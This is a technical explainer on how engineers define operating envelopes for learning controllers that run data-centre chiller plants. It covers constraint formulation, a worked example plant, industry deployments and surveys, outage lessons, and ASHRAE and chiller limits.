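# Designing operating envelopes for autonomous control of industrial plants

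## What an operating envelope is, and how a cooling plant works

An operating envelope is the set of plant conditions and control actions within which an automatic controller may act without human approval. Engineers define one when they give control of a physical process, such as cooling a data centre or purifying natural gas, to software that chooses its own settings. Outside the envelope, an operator or a simpler program whose behaviour the staff already know takes over.

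A conventional control program hardly needs a separate envelope, since its rules already fix what the plant will do in each situation its author thought of. A controller that learns from data can choose combinations of settings that nobody has tried on that plant. Some of these save energy, but others could overheat a server hall, so somebody has to write down in advance the limits the software must stay within.

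"Operating envelope" often has a narrower meaning. In a 2024 description of its data centres, Meta used it for the conditions of the air supplied to its servers, 18–30 °C and 13–80% relative humidity. An autonomous controller's envelope has to cover actions as well as conditions, because after a bad command every reading can stay in range for an hour before the problem appears.

### Conditions, actions and health

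The agent is the learning or optimising controller that chooses setpoints and switches equipment on and off. A setpoint is a target value, such as a water temperature, that a local control loop then tries to hold. Write x for the measured condition of the plant: temperatures, flows, heat load, weather, which machines are running. Write h for the health of the equipment, meaning which machines are available, how much capacity each still has and which sensors deserve trust. The envelope for a plant in health h is then

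E(h) = { (x, u) : x ∈ X(h) and u ∈ U(x, h) }

where u is one complete command, X(h) is the set of conditions in which the agent may act at all, and U(x, h) is the set of commands it may send in condition x. In practice U(x, h) is enough on its own, if the engineer leaves it empty wherever x lies outside X(h). An empty set means that the agent has no permitted command, and a fallback (another controller, or a fixed plant condition) has to take over. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that DeepMind and Google ran on two real chiller plants, one at a university and one at a mixed-use commercial building. When its constraints left it no command to choose from, it gave control back to the plant's ordinary program.

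An action constraint limits the command u itself, such as "no chiller setpoint below 6 °C", and software can check it before sending the command. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, such as "the supply water stays below 15 °C for the next half-hour". The agent can only predict whether this limit will hold when it picks a command. U(x, h) has to respect both kinds of constraint, so deciding whether a command belongs to it depends partly on a forecast.

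Health needs its own symbol, h, because it changes while the plant looks the same. Luo and colleagues observed that scale, biofilm and dirt build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months and years and lower its capacity. Cleaning restores its efficiency at once. An envelope without h could be correct when written but too permissive a year later.

### The two water loops and the layers of control

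Nearly all the electricity that servers draw turns into heat, and in many large data centres chilled water carries it away. A water-cooled plant has two loops. In the chilled-water loop, pumps send cold water to the server halls, where it absorbs heat before returning. At recent efficient sites, the water typically goes out at 17–20 °C and comes back 5–8 °C warmer, at 20–25 °C, according to *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the data-centre research body Uptime Institute.

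Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool the returning chilled water. Refrigerant evaporates in one heat exchanger and draws heat out of the water. A compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure, and it condenses in a second heat exchanger, where it gives up the heat to the condenser-water loop. That loop runs to cooling towers outside, where fans blow air through the water and some of it evaporates, cooling the rest. Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth), so towers cool less effectively on a humid day than on a dry day at the same temperature.

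In cold weather, some plants can cool the chilled water without running the compressors. This is called free cooling, although pumps and fans still draw power. Free cooling and compressor cooling have different actions and limits, so the envelope changes when the plant switches between them.

A cooling plant has layers of control. At the bottom, local loops hold each machine at its setpoints. A chiller adjusts its compressor until the water leaving it reaches the target temperature, and a pump changes speed until the pressure difference across the water loop is right. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) names PID control as the common method for controlling temperature. A PID loop reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in the error (Rawat, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, 2026). Above the local loops, a supervisory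 layer chooses the setpoints and the number of machines to run. In most plants this layer is a rule-based controller, a fixed program called the sequence of operations.

The agent replaces the rule-based controller but leaves the local loops and interlocks in place. Interlocks are protections built into the equipment that stop a machine regardless of the controller's commands.

Supervisory control can save energy by managing trade-offs between machines, which fixed rules capture only coarsely. Colder condenser water, for example, takes more fan power in the towers but reduces compressor power in the chillers, and the best balance shifts with load and weather. The best number of chillers to run also depends on load. In data from one of Luo and colleagues' plants, two chillers drew more power than one at a load of about 700 kW and less than one at about 2,800 kW.

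### What the agent changes, and how often

At one of those plants, Luo and colleagues gave the agent twelve values to set, including one temperature for each of three chillers. The ranges below are converted to metric units.

| Command | Range |
|---|---|
| Chiller water temperature (three separate setpoints) | 4.4–11.1 °C |
| Number of chillers running with compressors | 0–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
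| Free-cooling water temperature | 5.6–11.1 °C |
| Number of cooling towers | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 4.4–37.8 °C |
| Condenser-water flow | 44–341 litres per second |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 86–138 kPa |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1–3 |

A list of fixed ranges like this is the crudest kind of envelope, because U depends on neither x nor h. It would allow the agent to run no chillers on the hottest day of the year. Luo and colleagues therefore added many more constraints, and they moved the choice of how many chillers to run from the learned part of the agent to a set of hand-written rules.

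The agent sent a new command every five minutes and had one minute to compute it from fresh readings. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, describes control intervals of minutes as normal for data-centre cooling. Large bodies of water warm slowly, so waiting a few minutes does little harm. Liquid-cooled AI servers can need faster control. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling agents, puts the lag of ordinary temperature feedback in such systems at three to five minutes, while the heat load can jump within seconds. Its agent monitors the racks' power draw and responds in under ten seconds.

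### Reinforcement learning and model-predictive control

In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions or from records of another controller's. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it looks for a policy (a rule that leads from conditions to actions) with the largest expected total:

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set the reward for each five-minute step to minus the energy the plant used in that step. Their agent retrained daily on the latest data. In 5% of its decisions, it deliberately tried a command that looked promising but whose effect it could not predict well.

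At each step, a model-predictive controller uses an explicit model of the plant to find the cheapest sequence of commands that stays within the limits over a fixed period ahead. It sends the first command, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Traditional data centres already use the method widely, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*. The drawback is that somebody has to build, check and maintain a model for each building, which Luo and colleagues gave as a reason for preferring reinforcement learning. Some newer controllers combine the two methods and plan ahead with a model learned from data.

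A learning controller has to explore, and Guo and Barooah (2025) warn in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* that exploration can drive a plant outside its normal and safe conditions. Designers therefore often train the agent in a simulator first, as Meta does. But simulators can be wrong in the same conditions that an exploring agent reaches. When Guo and Barooah cut the condenser-water flow in a widely used chiller model to a tenth of its normal value, the model predicted that the water would leave the condenser at 90 °C. No real chiller would produce that temperature, and the water should stay below 48.9 °C to protect pipes and towers. An agent trained on that model would have learned a false picture of how the plant behaves near its limits. This is a good reason to write the envelope separately rather than rely on the agent having learned it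 in training. U(x, h) does not depend on how the agent reaches its choice, so the same envelope can serve a learning agent, a predictive controller or a mixture of the two.

### The example plant

An invented plant, with round numbers, will serve as the running example.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chillers | three, of 3,500 kW each |
| Peak heat load | 7,000 kW |
| Water in the chilled-water loop | 100 cubic metres |
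| Heat that warms this water by 1 K | about 419 MJ |
| Flow | 300 kg/s |
| Highest permitted supply-water temperature | 15 °C |
| Time to start a standby chiller | 5 minutes |

Two chillers can carry the peak load, and the third is a spare. Engineers call this N+1 because the plant has one more machine than the load requires, so any one can fail. The five-minute start time is an assumption, and a real envelope should use a time measured on the actual machine.

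At peak load the water returns from the halls 7,000 / (300 × 4.19) ≈ 5.6 K warmer than it left, which is within Talib's typical range. The 15 °C limit is somewhat colder than the supply temperatures Talib gives for new data centres, but warmer than the chiller settings in the Luo plant, which also had to dry the air for people.

When the chillers remove less heat than the halls put in, the loop warms at a rate of

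dT/dt = (heat load − cooling) / (419 MJ/K)

That comes to 1.0 K a minute with no cooling at peak load. The formula treats the loop as a well-mixed tank, but water takes about five and a half minutes to travel round it, so the temperature at the plant's outlet can jump well before the average has moved. The simple rate is good enough to show how an envelope works, but an engineer should test the real loop before relying on a tight figure.

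Suppose the load is 4,000 kW, two chillers are running, the supply water is at 10 °C, and the agent considers stopping one chiller. The other would fall 500 kW short, but the loop would warm by only 0.07 K a minute, so the supply would take about 70 minutes to reach 15 °C. Every reading would look fine for over an hour. Luo and colleagues' plant had a rule that no chiller should switch on and off more than once in two hours. Under such a rule, the stopped chiller could not restart in time and the plant would have to use its spare to correct the agent's choice, so U(x, h) should exclude the stop command.

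At a load of 3,000 kW one chiller is enough, but whether the agent may stop the other depends on the supply water temperature. If the remaining chiller trips, the water warms by 0.43 K a minute, or about 2.1 K before a standby chiller is running. The supply then peaks at about 12 °C if it started at 10 °C, but exceeds the limit if it started at 13.5 °C. The envelope therefore includes stopping the second chiller at 10 °C but not at 13.5 °C, even though the load, equipment and command are the same.

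The allowed commands also depend on the health of the equipment. With one chiller away for repair and a load of 6,000 kW, both remaining chillers have to run and there is no spare, so U(x, h) cannot contain a command that stops either. A cautious owner might leave U(x, h) empty for that state of health and let the rule-based controller run the plant until the third chiller returns.

### Who runs such agents in late 2026

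Agents that write setpoints without a person approving each one are in regular use, though most of the public evidence comes from the companies that built or bought them. Google gave an agent control of cooling in several data centres in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In 2021 Meta began piloting an agent that sets only the supply airflow, and by 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres, most of which use outside air and evaporation instead of chillers. Talib also lists Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre, where an agent controls chiller loads, setpoints and cooling towers.

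In March 2026 Phaidra announced that its reinforcement-learning agent was sending setpoints to the units that distribute coolant to AI servers, and that the cloud company CoreWeave was extending it across its liquid-cooled sites. In June FLUIX AI (2026) reported that its software had taken direct control of cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, within guardrails the operators had set. Outside data centres, Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have commissioned several reinforcement-learning agents on one unit of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia and left the existing interlocks in place, as Engineer Live reported in *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*.

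These are still exceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being in its early stages. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators which decisions they would leave to a suitably trained AI. Only 31% would let it set values such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. Pre-defined ranges are the simplest form of envelope, so about two-thirds of respondents declined even with an envelope in place. *Most corporate IT is off premises* (Dubie, 2026) quotes an Uptime analyst's view that many operators are "nowhere near the point" of handing over many control tasks. However, the survey did not specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues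 suspect that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers.

It is harder to establish whether anyone lets a language model write setpoints. In August 2025 Talib said flatly that data centres were not using language models to control chilled water, and research since then gives little reason to think this has changed. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and found no sustained operational use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 were done entirely in simulation. The main exception was a pilot in a real office, where a language model issued heating and cooling setpoints for about seven and a half weeks, with people in the loop.

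One of the simulated systems took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for a chiller plant controller that acts every few minutes. Neubauer and colleagues are more concerned about safety than speed, since prompts alone cannot enforce temperature and capacity limits. They recommend using a language model to propose setpoints and a physics-based model to approve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common models in the studies they reviewed, so most of those studies are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

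Commercial products are advancing faster than the published research. Donnellan and colleagues found that some of the largest makers of data-centre management software were adding language-model functions. In October 2026 Honeywell introduced a platform whose AI agents can "autonomously coordinate actions" across existing building systems, with a pilot at an NVIDIA campus, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). The same month Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE announced plans for industrial agents that would recommend or initiate corrective actions but leave critical decisions to staff, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Readers cannot tell from the word "agent" in such announcements what kind of software is involved, since Phaidra uses it for reinforcement learning.

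None of this is a documented case of a language model with standing permission to write setpoints in a data-centre chiller plant. Talib's statement probably still holds for these plants, but it is less certain than in 2025 because operators who have tried specialised AI are reluctant to publish their results.

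## Why writing the limits can be harder than running the plant

Experienced operators keep chiller plants running without a complete list of what must never happen. An agent needs such a list because it may do anything the list doesn't forbid. This difference is the basis for the claim that writing the limits can be harder than running the plant. Several arguments support the claim, some better than others.

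### Judging one situation or all of them

Whoever writes an operating envelope has to judge every situation in advance, while an operator judges only the current one. Luo and colleagues found this when preparing their agent with the building managers and with Trane, which provided the building management systems. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke any limit, but listing all the limits beforehand was very difficult, especially in a mathematical form that software could use. The managers had never thought about limits this way, so the team had to create the list for the agent, "to the best of everyone's knowledge". The list ended up with 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints.

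The decision to stop the second chiller in the example plant shows why the work grows. An operator on the night shift decides for one load and one water temperature, but the designer needs an answer for all of them. If the remaining chiller trips, the loop warms by about 1 K for every 1,400 kW of load before a standby is running, so stopping the second chiller is acceptable when

load ≤ 3,500 kW and supply temperature ≤ 15 °C − load / 1,400

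with the load in kilowatts. At 3,000 kW the water can be no warmer than about 12.9 °C.

This rule assumes that a standby chiller is available and starts at the first attempt, that the thermometer is right, and that the load will stay below 3,500 kW until the stopped chiller may run again. The designer has to think of all these assumptions months earlier, for every combination of working and broken machines, while the operator only has to think of whichever one is doubtful that night, perhaps because a colleague mentioned at the shift change that chiller 3 had been slow to start.

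Luo and colleagues' list of constraints contained mistakes. Some constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permitted command. The team also regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the constraints had prevented the agent from choosing an action that it would otherwise have chosen and that the old controller had taken. The team then relaxed the constraints.

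The rule-based controller also sometimes broke the observation constraints, about as often as the agent did. In some of these cases the limit was too tight for either controller to keep. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that suitable limits for an AI are hard to write. It could also mean that the plant had been running outside sensible limits before the agent was installed and nobody had minded. Either way, a controller that the managers already relied on did not meet their own description of acceptable operation. The managers would tolerate small breaches, but the team found it very hard to get them to quantify how bad a breach was.

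Most of the mistakes Luo and colleagues describe made the envelope too small. Such mistakes are easier to notice, because a limit that is too tight soon wastes energy or leaves the agent with no permitted command. A limit that is too loose goes unnoticed until the agent uses the gap and something goes wrong, so the mistakes they describe don't show that managers err on the safe side.

People who write instructions for human operators have the same problem. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants expect the operator to fill the gaps. An agent won't use common sense about the plant to fill gaps in its envelope unless somebody has built that in.

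Bainbridge also suggested a way to shorten the list. She preferred checks on the effects of actions, except where a fixed sequence matters, because these checks make no assumptions about how the operator achieves them. One limit on supply temperature can replace dozens of limits on chillers, pumps and valves. For an agent, however, such a limit is an observation constraint, so an engineer who relies on it has to trust the forecast more.

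### What operators know and the agent does not

Operators also know things that no sensor records. For example, a bearing may sound rough, or a valve may stick unless someone opens it past the intended position and then brings it back. An operator who knows this avoids relying on that equipment and may never mention the problem to anyone.

*How data center pros handle a snow day* (Hurley, 2026) gives examples from the storms of that January. Technicians at a site in North Carolina made hourly rounds and restarted a generator when its fuel line was at risk of gelling. In Houston, technicians found and sealed a leak from frozen pipes. The chief operating officer of DataBank, which runs the site, said such a leak could affect a critical air-conditioning unit and overheat the data centre. But DataBank also has engineers who watch remotely for leaks and unexpected temperatures, so sensors can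 detect some of what people notice on their rounds.

The argument is therefore weaker than it looks. A vibration sensor can detect a bad bearing, and a sticking valve shows up as a difference between its commanded and measured positions. Often the agent misses such faults because nobody fitted the sensor or connected it to the agent. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available measurements as inputs, because with so little data a smaller set gave better predictions. Their agent had less information than the plant's computers, and even less than the staff.

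Limits are harder to write when they depend on knowledge that operators cannot easily put into words. *Expert Mind* (2026), which proposes a system for preserving expertise in the energy sector, traces the idea of such tacit knowledge to Michael Polanyi. Böhle, in *Relevance of Experience-based Work in Modern Processes*, argues that people cannot operate complex technical systems effectively without experience and sensory perception. If that is right, an envelope written only from manuals and sensor logs will be incomplete.

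Research in nuclear plants suggests that much of this knowledge can be recovered. In the 1990s Mumaw, Roth and colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants during normal running, partly to uncover undocumented practices, according to a talk abstract from the Krasnow Institute. One plant had an older control room with hard-wired instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer technology. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* describes strong similarities between the two in what made monitoring difficult and how operators coped. Even in a heavily regulated industry, operators relied on habits that weren't in the manual, and outsiders could describe those habits after watching for long enough.

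How an engineer asks for the limits probably matters a good deal. *Expert Mind* recommends think-aloud sessions, in which experts explain their reasoning while they solve a problem, and structured interviews like those already used in aviation and nuclear energy. Thinking aloud starts from a case, which suits managers who can judge a situation but cannot list the rules. For the example plant, an engineer could take fifty hours from the logs, add fifty invented ones, and ask each operator which they would have objected to and why. Their objections would make a better first draft of the limits than their answers on a blank form headed "constraints".

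### Routine operation and the edge of the envelope

A plant under routine control operates in a small part of its possible range, so its records show that certain settings worked but give very little evidence of where trouble begins. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from a rule-based controller, and many of the commands in them never changed. Models trained on these records often predicted from the plant's condition alone, regardless of the commands. The team eventually trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although they had roughly ten times as much from the rule-based controller.

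An agent searches much more widely. Luo and colleagues' agent considered up to 100,000 commands that met the action constraints every five minutes, or up to 29 million a day. If a mistake in the constraints let through one bad command in a million, the agent would consider about 29 of them a day. It would send one whenever its model predicted that the command would cause no breach and use the least energy.

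Suppose somebody enters 17 °C instead of 15 °C as the highest supply temperature for the example plant. If operators always run at 10 °C, the error could have no effect for ten years. An agent might raise the temperature past 15 °C within days, because warmer chilled water usually saves compressor power. Luo and colleagues saw their agent push the supply water temperature towards its upper limit of 7.2 °C.

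SIMA Intelligent Buildings (2026), a company that sells agents that control cooling, describes the opposite behaviour in *AI – The Limit of Optimization Potential*. It says that setpoints in its installations stay near the middle of their ranges, but gives no measurements. It also claims an average efficiency gain of 48%, far above the energy savings of 9% and 13% that Luo and colleagues measured.

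Still, the company could be right about some setpoints. The trade-off between tower fans and compressors often puts the best condenser-water temperature somewhere in the middle of its range, whereas with chilled water the energy saving tends to continue up to the limit. The tendency to seek the edge is therefore a reason to take the most care over limits that prevent further energy savings.

### Limits the plant already has

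Few engineers have to write the limits from scratch. SIMA Intelligent Buildings points out that any reasonably programmed building control system already has minimum and maximum setpoints for water temperatures and flows, which an agent can use from its first day. The company concedes that in many plants these are just the manufacturer's limits plus a buffer, designed to protect the equipment. Such ranges would keep a chiller from freezing its water, but because they are fixed, they don't adjust to the load.

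Another option that takes little work is to keep the agent close to what the plant has done before. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, tried this on a year of records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. They write that operators are often reluctant to make small adjustments by hand because the safe envelope is not obvious and the benefit can be smaller than the daily noise. Their envelope had only a few rules. Supply water could rise by at most 1.5 °C and never above a fixed cap, no loop could fall below 90% of its actual flow, and the loops still had to remove nearly all the heat.

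Within those rules, and in a replay of old data that changed no real setpoints, their model recovered up to 96% of the cooling energy it had identified as waste. But that waste came to only about 85 MWh in the year, between 1% and 2% of what the site's cooling and supporting equipment used. Frontier was already very efficient, and the model defined waste by comparison with the plant's own usual behaviour, so it could not find savings from running the plant in a new way. The study does show that someone can write a modest envelope quickly, if the owner accepts modest savings.

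### Written limits and human error

Software can check a written limit before every command, at any hour. Bainbridge accepted that when designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies the criteria more accurately. People are particularly bad at watching for rare events. She cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

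A failure in November 2025 shows what can happen when a limit exists on paper and nothing enforces it. Cooling failed at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, that hosts the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, and trading stopped for more than ten hours. The site's owner, CyrusOne, told Bloomberg that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME added that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually led several chillers to fail.

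The day before Thanksgiving, workers departed from protocol when they switched the towers to a cold-weather mode, according to a confidential report on the causes described by Carrier Management (2025). The site was roughly two decades old and had not automated critical functions, the same article reports, and industry executives blamed the lack of automation to override human lapses. The trouble began about 12 hours before the markets went down, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), and CyrusOne first warned clients at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November.

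Spare chillers evidently did not prevent the failure. CyrusOne's *Data Centers* page advertises two spare chillers for each data hall in one of the site's plants, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether they served the affected halls. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classed the event as a mechanical and thermal single-point failure. When all the chillers depend on the same towers or procedure, one mistake can disable the spares as well.

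The outage is good evidence for automatic checks. There were hours of warning, so software that compared the state of the towers with the protocol could have raised an alarm or refused the change of mode, provided it had sensors on the parts that workers drain by hand. The outage is weaker evidence for giving control to an agent. None of these accounts mentions a learning controller, and an agent's envelope would not stop a contractor from opening the wrong valve. Writing the limit was also not the hard part in Aurora, since the procedure already existed. CyrusOne responded with revised cold-weather procedures, more engineers on site, further training and extra cooling capacity.

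Surveys suggest that Aurora was not unusual in this respect. In *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), 92% of operators who answered said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. Asked for up to three ways people had contributed, 59% named staff who did not follow procedures, which favours having software enforce the limits. But 36% named incorrect procedures, and software would enforce a wrong limit as strictly as a right one. The survey covers failures of all kinds of IT service, not just cooling, and has no comparison group of sites under autonomous control, so it cannot show whether agents would have done better.

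### What the envelope leaves to people

Bainbridge's central point is that a designer who wants to remove the unreliable operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. With an operating envelope, those tasks are handling the conditions outside X(h), where the agent has no permission to act. The engineer leaves these conditions out because they are rare, poorly understood or hard to put into rules, so the staff have to handle them, usually when something has already gone wrong.

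The staff may also be less ready than before. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use and that knowledge of a process develops only through practice and feedback. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A rule-based controller already gives chiller plant operators less practice than manual control would, so an agent would continue an old trend.

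Operators learn which commands to worry about by running the plant, and that knowledge is needed for writing limits as well as for handling emergencies. If an owner waits until the agent has been in charge for five years, the operators who could correct the envelope may have retired or forgotten the details. It is better to question them before the agent starts, and to record the reason for each limit alongside the number.

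### When the claim holds

How hard the limits are to write depends largely on how far the agent may depart from what the plant already does. Luo and colleagues' agent chose how many chillers and pumps to run as well as temperatures, and they note that it therefore had significantly more constraints than the earlier agent in Google's data centres. Meta's agent sets only the supply airflow and presumably needed even fewer than that earlier agent.

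In the example plant, suppose the agent may move the supply-water setpoint between 9 and 11 °C while the rule-based controller still decides which machines run. An engineer could write that envelope from existing ranges, a limit on how fast the setpoint changes and a few equipment checks, so running the plant would remain the harder job. Once the agent may also stop chillers, switch to free cooling and choose flows, the limits start to depend on one another, and the logs contain little data on the new combinations. The claim that writing the limits is harder than running the plant is convincing in this case, and more so if the equipment is old and only the night shift knows its quirks.

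Limits are also harder to write for a plant that cannot simply stop. Bainbridge advised automatically shutting down any process that can be stopped cheaply and simply, and a rough envelope with generous margins may be good enough for such a process. A data centre cannot stop its cooling while its servers are running, so whenever the plant leaves the envelope, it needs another way to keep the water cold. The designer has to work out in advance which conditions leave enough time to switch over.

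## Finding the limits and setting the margins

An engineer can list the limits by starting with the servers and working back through the machines that cool them. Contracts and regulations add a few more. Every limit needs a margin so that ordinary errors in measurement and control don't carry the plant past it.

### What the servers need

Most data centres start from the guidelines of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. ASHRAE's *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments, Fifth Edition* (2021) gives two temperature ranges for the air entering a server. The recommended range is 18–27 °C for most equipment. The allowable range depends on the server's class. It is 15–32 °C for class A1 and wider for A2 to A4.

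DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, to which two of the responsible committee's chairs contributed, explains the difference between the allowable and recommended ranges. Manufacturers test their equipment across the allowable range, but under extreme load a server there may slow down to stay cool. The committee chose the recommended range with reliability, power use and noise in mind, and left a buffer for short excursions such as a cooling failure. An agent permitted to run anywhere in the allowable range would use up that buffer to save energy, so the servers would already be warm when the next cooling failure began.

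Some densely packed servers need cooler air. ASHRAE's 2021 guidelines put them in a new class, H1, with upper limits of 22 °C (recommended) and 25 °C (allowable), according to Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2021), written by a contributor to the guidelines. Only the manufacturer can tell an owner whether a server belongs to this class.

These limits apply to air, but the agent in the example plant controls water. Suppose air leaves the cooling coils 7 K warmer than the water entering them. For the supply water, the recommended H1 limit then becomes 22 − 7 = 15 °C, the limit used in the example plant, and the allowable limit becomes 18 °C. The temperature difference depends on the coils, the airflow and the load, so an engineer should measure it at full load, when it is likely to be largest.

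ASHRAE also limits how fast the air temperature may change. The limits are 5 K in any 15 minutes and 20 K in an hour for most servers, and 5 K in an hour for tape drives. An agent that sends a new setpoint every five minutes should therefore raise it by no more than about 1.5 K at a time, or 0.4 K if the hall stores data on tape.

The humidity limit can depend on air pollution, which the control system never measures. Some polluting gases corrode silver and copper faster when humidity is high, so the 2021 edition has separate recommended humidity ranges for clean and polluted sites. Owners find out which range applies by placing small strips of the two metals in the hall and tracking how fast they corrode.

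Liquid-cooled servers have their own classes, most named after the warmest water they accept: W17, W27, W32, W40 and W45. A server now belongs to a class only if it runs at full speed across the class's entire temperature range. Upsite reports that before 2021 some manufacturers claimed the 45 °C class for servers that worked only up to some point between 32 and 45 °C, so engineers should be careful about copying limits from older data sheets.

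The guidelines are voluntary, so an owner may choose another range after weighing energy savings against reliability, though DCD advises checking the server warranties first. Meta's upper limit of 30 °C is above the recommended range. Meta also needs a limit related to airflow, because its agent controls it. Too little air lets hot exhaust return to the servers, so the company either limits how much the air may warm on its way to them or keeps the pressure higher on the cold side of the racks than on the hot side.

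### What the chillers tolerate

Chillers of 3,500 kW usually have centrifugal compressors, which raise the pressure of the refrigerant gas by flinging it outwards with a fast-spinning wheel. Most of the typical limits below come from Daikin Applied's manufacturer's guide, *Centrifugal Chiller Fundamentals* (2021). The figure for minimum load also appears in the ASHRAE handbook chapter *Liquid-Chilling Systems*.

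| Quantity | Typical limit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled water leaving the chiller | at least 3.3 °C | freezing |
| Water speed in evaporator tubes | at least 0.7–0.9 m/s, at most 3.7 m/s | poor heat transfer; erosion |
| Water speed in condenser tubes | 0.9–3.0 m/s | fouling; erosion |
| Change in evaporator flow | at most 50% a minute | freezing; unstable temperature |
| Condenser water entering the chiller | at least about 13 °C | too little refrigerant flow |
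| Load, with condenser water at its design temperature | at least about 50% of capacity | surge |

These figures are good enough for a first draft. The final envelope should use the documents that came with the machine, which Trane's *Minimum Evaporator Flow Rate* ranks above the general catalogue.

**Surge.** Lift is the rise in the refrigerant's pressure between evaporation and condensation. The most lift a compressor can produce is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 60% speed it can produce only about 36% of its full-speed lift. If the plant needs more lift than the compressor can produce, refrigerant stops flowing through the wheel, cooling stops, and the motor's work heats the compressor instead. In a surge, the gas reverses every few seconds, flowing backwards until pressure builds up again, and each reversal strains the bearings that hold the shaft in place.

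A compressor surges more easily when lift is high or load is low. Warmer condenser water and colder chilled water both increase the lift. ASHRAE also lists dirty heat exchangers, weak cooling towers and low condenser flow as causes of surge. The limit is therefore a curve relating load to lift, which a fixed range for each setpoint cannot reproduce. Most centrifugal chillers can turn down to about 10% of full load, but typically only if the condenser water gets cooler as the load falls.

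This limit can conflict with others. Suppose the example plant's chillers surge below 50% load on the most humid days. At a heat load of 3,000 kW, two chillers would each run at 43%, so the agent should stop one. But if the supply water is at 13.5 °C, the rule from the previous section forbids that, because the remaining chiller might trip. The agent then has no permitted command. It could have avoided this by cooling the water below 12.9 °C while the load was still high enough for two chillers. An engineer who wrote the two limits separately might not notice the conflict until it made the agent give up control.

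**Freezing and flow.** The refrigerant in an evaporator is colder than the water leaving it, by about 1 K in Daikin Applied's typical case, so ice can form in a tube while the outlet thermometer still reads above 0 °C. With supply water at 10 °C or more, low flow is a more likely cause of freezing than a low setpoint. Trane explains that water moving slowly through the tubes stops mixing and gives up less heat, so the refrigerant gets colder until the chiller trips. Carrier, another manufacturer, warns that a sudden drop in flow can also freeze the tubes or shut the machine down, because the chiller keeps cooling at its old rate until its controls react.

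How fast the flow may change depends on the chiller's own controls. *Chiller System Design and Control*, a Trane manual, describes one controller that can handle a reduction of 50% a minute and another that permits changes of less than 2% a minute. When a second chiller starts and the pumps keep the total flow constant, opening its valve halves the flow through the first. The valve can open in a minute with the better controller, but would need more than 25 minutes with the other, five times as long as the example plant allows for starting a standby.

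**Condenser water can be too cold.** Colder water reduces the compressor's work, but the machine still needs some lift because the pressure difference pushes refrigerant through it and, in many designs, helps return oil to the compressor. ASHRAE's *Errata to Fundamentals of Design and Control of Central Chilled-Water Plants* (2025) puts the minimum lift at about 5.6 K for machines with an oil pump.

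A minimum lift makes the lowest acceptable condenser-water temperature depend on the chilled-water setpoint. In Daikin Applied's typical case, the refrigerant condenses about 1.1 K above the temperature of the water leaving the condenser and evaporates about 1.1 K below that of the chilled water leaving the evaporator. To keep the condensing and evaporating temperatures 5.6 K apart, the condenser water has to leave about 3.4 K warmer than the chilled water. That is 13.4 °C when the chilled water leaves at 10 °C, and 17.4 °C when it leaves at 14 °C. An agent that raises the chilled-water setpoint to save energy therefore also raises the minimum for the condenser water. Luo and colleagues allowed their agent tower-water temperatures as low as 4.4 °C, which makes sense for free cooling but is far too cold for a compressor like Daikin Applied's.

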